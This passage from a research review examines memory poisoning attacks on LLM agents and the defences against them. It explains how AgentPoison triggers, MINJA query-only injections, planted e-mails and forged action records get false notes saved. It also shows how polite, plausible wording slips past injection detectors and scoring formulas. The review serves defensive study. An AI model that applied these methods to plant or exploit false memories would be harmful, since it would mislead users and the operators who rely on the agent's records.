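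A check at that point can examine only the assistant's own wording, as with the laundered notes that Louck describes. The only other note about Priya's address gives the old one, which the new note supposedly replaces. Preferences are even harder to verify, because only the user is an authority on what they want. If a note records that the user wants refunds paid into a joint account, no outside document can confirm it.

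### How notes get into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways an agent comes to save something:

- It obeys an explicit request to remember a statement.
- It follows a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful.
- It summarises a session that is ending or has grown too long.
- It turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

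Only an explicit request has to contain a command. In the other cases the model decides what to keep, so it can store a false statement that looks useful or appears often enough to seem important.

The harm also comes later. The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t).

Here M_t is the memory after session t, τ_t is the record of that session, x_t is the user's request, and c_t is what the agent retrieves for it. U and ρ are the memory system's save and retrieve operations. A false e-mail in session 3 changes M₃ and can influence every later session without appearing in any of them. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, no single session then contains evidence of both the injection and its effect. Software can connect the two only if it recorded where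 the memory entry came from, as Louck's TMA-NM does.

### Attacks that need less and less access

Early work assumed that the attacker could write to the store. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted records in the memories or document stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. Each record contained a trigger phrase. An optimiser chose the phrase so that requests containing it had embeddings close to each other and far from everything else, so the agent retrieved the planted records only when the phrase appeared. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, retrieval succeeded 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. However, the trigger also had to appear in the user's request, which an attacker often can't arrange.

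*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements. Its attack, MINJA, targets agents whose users share one memory. For example, the attacker asks questions that lead the agent to confuse one patient with another in its reasoning. The agent saves that reasoning and imitates it when another user asks about the same patient. Such agents often decide what to save based on feedback from the user, who in this case is the attacker. Across three types of agent, the attacker got records into memory 98.2% of the time and changed later reasoning 76.8% of the time.

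A saved MINJA record pairs an ordinary question with reasoning that the agent wrote itself, so a check for unusual questions or text the agent didn't write would not flag it.

Those figures may depend on how little else the memory contains. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent with 50 wordings of the false instruction. They then added six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient.

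| Genuine records | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The last two rows used four planted records instead of two. If no other records had accumulated, the memory held only ten, six genuine and four planted, so retrieving ten returned all of them.

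Records about other patients hardly compete with the planted ones, so the attack would not necessarily be much harder in a hospital with millions of records, although Sunil and colleagues conclude that it would be. PoisonedRAG succeeded in stores of millions of passages for the same reason. Genuine records on the same subject seem to protect the agent, but for many personal facts it has none. Sunil and colleagues also tested only one pair of patients and one question, and their agent retrieved records by counting differing characters instead of comparing embeddings.

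An outsider may be able to plant memories without an account. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent e-mails and calendar invitations to simulated office assistants built from five memory systems and four language models. In one scenario, as in Priya's case, an e-mail claimed that a colleague's address had changed. The assistants saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and the attack changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The least vulnerable system, ExpeL, stores past plans and treats them as examples instead of established facts.

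### What injection detectors miss

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. Both used the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once saved, it affected a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES.

The difference was largest for plausible false facts that contained no command. Multiplying the two rates for that category gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Saving freely and loading memory automatically are convenient, but they also make the memory easier to poison.

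Dash and colleagues then ran four prompt-injection defences on the planted content. "Visible signs" are commands to remember something, hidden conditions or repeated claims. "Plausible" content looks like an ordinary fact, a past success or a normal procedure.

| Defence | Caught: visible signs | Caught: plausible | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
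| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than planted text. PromptArmor did best, but it missed more than half of the plausible planted text, such as a document saying that re-entering a Wi-Fi password on a certain website is standard practice. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell from 68% to 62% after it was adapted to memory attacks.

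Torres and colleagues found an even sharper drop. PromptArmor, this time running on an OpenAI model, detected 85% of their payloads when the wording was commanding and 6% when it was polite and descriptive.

### A-MemGuard: comparing what memories suggest

If a note looks harmless by itself, a check can look at what it would make the agent do. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a memory that tells an agent to prioritise urgent-looking e-mails. That is reasonable advice until a phishing message arrives. Their defence works as follows:

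1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four in most tests.
2. For each memory mᵢ, the model explains how it would apply to the request. It then reduces the explanation to a path ρᵢ, a chain of entities and the relations between them.
3. The program gives each path a score sᵢ for how far it diverges from the whole group, and drops any memory with sᵢ above a threshold τ.
4. It stores the rejected path as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with past lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

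In the phishing case, three memories might lead the agent to check the sender and the fourth might lead it to reply at once, so the fourth is the outlier. This applies the idea of voting among documents to proposed reasoning instead of answers.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure matches the results for the retrieval stage on health records, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The table shows how often AgentPoison succeeded from start to finish. StrategyQA is a benchmark of questions that need several steps of reasoning.

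| Model and retriever | Health records, without and with A-MemGuard | StrategyQA, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36% | 36% → 23% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPR | 100% → 36% | 48% → 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 13% | 28% → 18% |
| Llama-3-8B, REALM | 100% → 6% | 54% → 34% |

Over a third of attacks succeeded even though planted memories almost never got through. This may be because the final measure counts some ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. The health-record percentages are all multiples of 1/47, so each probably comes from only 47 cases. Accuracy on harmless health-record tasks fell by 10 to 12 points in two of the four combinations and barely changed in the others.

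Against MINJA on general-knowledge questions, A-MemGuard lowered attack success from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama-3.1-8B.

The defence worked much better when the agent had more memories to compare. On health records, attack success was 42% when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. Without such a defence, Sunil and colleagues found that attack success rose as the agent retrieved more records, because each extra record was another chance to retrieve a planted one.

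### Facts that nothing else covers

Torres and colleagues argue that A-MemGuard is inapplicable to memories that store facts, because facts offer no comparable reasoning paths. They don't test this, and "inapplicable" may be too strong, since the model can write a path for any memory. But comparing those paths may not help. For the request to e-mail Priya, the assistant might retrieve her false new address, her office hours, the refund deadline and the user's preference for short messages. Each leads to a different path, and only the first concerns where to send the form, so the false address may not stand out any more than the deadline does. If the assistant also retrieves the old address, the vote between the two addresses is tied.

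A single memory has no group to be compared with, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the comparison in that case. The software records that it skipped the check and doesn't treat the memory as safe, but the operator still has to decide whether the agent may use it.

An attacker can also fill the memory with entries that agree with each other. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant a few entries but fails once the planted entries form the consensus. Wei and colleagues assume that most memories are genuine, so their claim doesn't cover this case. Planted entries may form a consensus more easily in a personal memory than in a large document store, because a user may have only two or three genuine notes on a subject.

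### Trust scores that reject everything or miss the attack

A program can score each note before saving it, instead of comparing it with other notes. Sunil and colleagues used a guard model to judge whether the agent's code was safe and relevant. Their program also compared the agent's answer with the correct one and looked for phrases typical of the attack. It saved only notes that scored high enough, and lowered their scores as they aged.

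With GPT-4o-mini, the memory stayed clean because the program rejected all 23 notes that reached it, leaving the memory empty. Only two of the 101 attack queries were among them, so most of the rejected notes were probably harmless.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the program saved 82 of 151 notes, and 54 of those were planted. All 82 had the maximum score of 1.0, so no stricter cutoff could have separated the planted notes from the genuine ones. The score mostly reflected the model's confidence. The program saved the planted notes even though it could look up correct answers in the test data, which an operator usually can't do.

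AM-Sentry, the defence by Torres and colleagues, shows how a formula can have a similar blind spot. In one version, a model rates each note from 0 to 1 for usefulness (u), trustworthiness (r), how clear its origin is (o) and how much its type resembles an instruction (t). The program saves the note if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6.

An instruction has t = 1, but a contact detail has t = 0.1 and a plain fact has t = 0. For Priya's new address, t(1 − o) can't exceed 0.1, even if the sender is unknown. If the model also rates the address as essential, the other condition holds even with r = 0, so the formula can't reject the note. In the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this version still saved 70% to 84% of the planted content.

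### When a change of mind looks like an attack

A program can also check for contradictions before the agent saves a note. But people change addresses, deadlines and preferences, and a genuine update looks the same as a planted one, as with the memo about the new travel office. A program that rejected every contradiction would never replace outdated notes.

AM-Sentry's strictest version gives little weight to contradictions between notes. A model scores each note on seven criteria, including potential harm, and the program immediately rejects notes that could do too much harm, for example by redirecting messages. For each remaining note, it combines the other six scores into a total between 0 and 1. Contradicting everything else in memory lowers a note's total by at most 0.1.

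This version let in about 15% of the planted content with three of the language models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. When a second check screened the notes at retrieval, the attack's overall success rate fell below 12% with the three models and to 20% with Llama. The test week included changes by design, such as extended deadlines, and the answer-quality score on the main memory system fell by no more than about 0.04.

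Those results are good, but they come largely from checking what a note could do and who sent it. A false statement that seems harmless, such as "the facilities office approves refunds," would probably get in more easily. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights by intuition and didn't test against attackers who knew the rules.

### Old rules that stay in force

An accepted update can still fail to take effect. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so that users can look up what was true earlier. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, and tested whether the agent would still receive the old policy and act on it. One old policy, for example, allowed a software release after a single review.

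Two of the systems, Graphiti and a version of mem0 with its default filter turned off, returned both the revoked policy and the current one. The revoked policy ranked higher in all nine scenarios, probably because old policies tended to use more absolute wording. Across nine language models, the agent took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the prompt showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out records marked as revoked lowered it to zero.

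Checking the source wouldn't have helped, because the organisation itself had written the revoked policy.

The filter needs a reliable mark, but the systems often didn't create one when they had to infer the change from ordinary text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung therefore built a guard that also checks for facts with incompatible values and withholds the older one. When the systems had extracted the facts themselves, the guard wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current facts across all configurations. An earlier version inferred the order from the search ranking when it had no dates. On one system, it kept the revoked policy, withheld the current one and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. When dates are missing, the final version keeps both facts and reports the conflict.

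Preferring the newer fact works for legitimate updates, but it would also help an attacker, whose false address for Priya is newer than the real one. The rule is safe only if the program first confirms that the source of the new fact was authorized to replace the old one.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

These experiments show that memory poisoning is feasible, but not how often criminals use it. Dash and colleagues list incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and cite security researchers for all three. The researchers' reports may describe demonstrations on real products, which show that the products are vulnerable but not that anyone has exploited them.

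Attackers have deceived AI agents in other ways. Torres and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them access to Instagram accounts. They present it as an example of an agent acting on false information, not of memory poisoning.

### Which document checks carry over

Of the checks used on documents, relevance checks transfer least well to agent memory. HERMES loads its saved notes at the start of each session, before there is a question to compare them with. If an agent searches its memory instead, a planted note about Priya's address would pass a relevance check because it is relevant to a request to e-mail Priya.

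Searching for clusters can help when an attacker floods the memory, but a single note was enough for many of the attacks on office assistants. Metadata may give memory software a better signal of coordinated attacks. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that such attacks show up in metadata, while existing defences look only at content. For instance, a burst of similar notes from several new accounts could look suspicious even if each note reads well.

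Comparing claims works best in a shared memory with many records of similar tasks, such as the health-record agent's. When a new note contradicts something in a personal memory, asking the user is more useful than rejecting the note. For example, the assistant could explain that an outside e-mail gives a new address for Priya and ask whether to save it.

Provenance also works for stored agent memory if the software records the source before the agent rewrites the text and checks at retrieval that the fact is still valid.

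Memory is easier to verify than documents in one respect, because software can log what an agent has done. Some attacks plant a false entry in the agent's record of its own work, such as a note that it has already validated a source, so that it skips the step. SENTINEL, the defence proposed in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, checks the text for signs of such forgeries. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports that a language model with a list of those signs could reword the entries until SENTINEL gave no protection. The paper's own defence compares memory entries about the agent's past actions with a log of what it did. It reduced attack success to 0%, with no false alarms in any of nine combinations of model and scenario.

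A log of the agent's actions can't confirm Priya's new address, because the agent only read about it. To confirm it, the agent would have to look her up in the staff directory or write to her at the old address.
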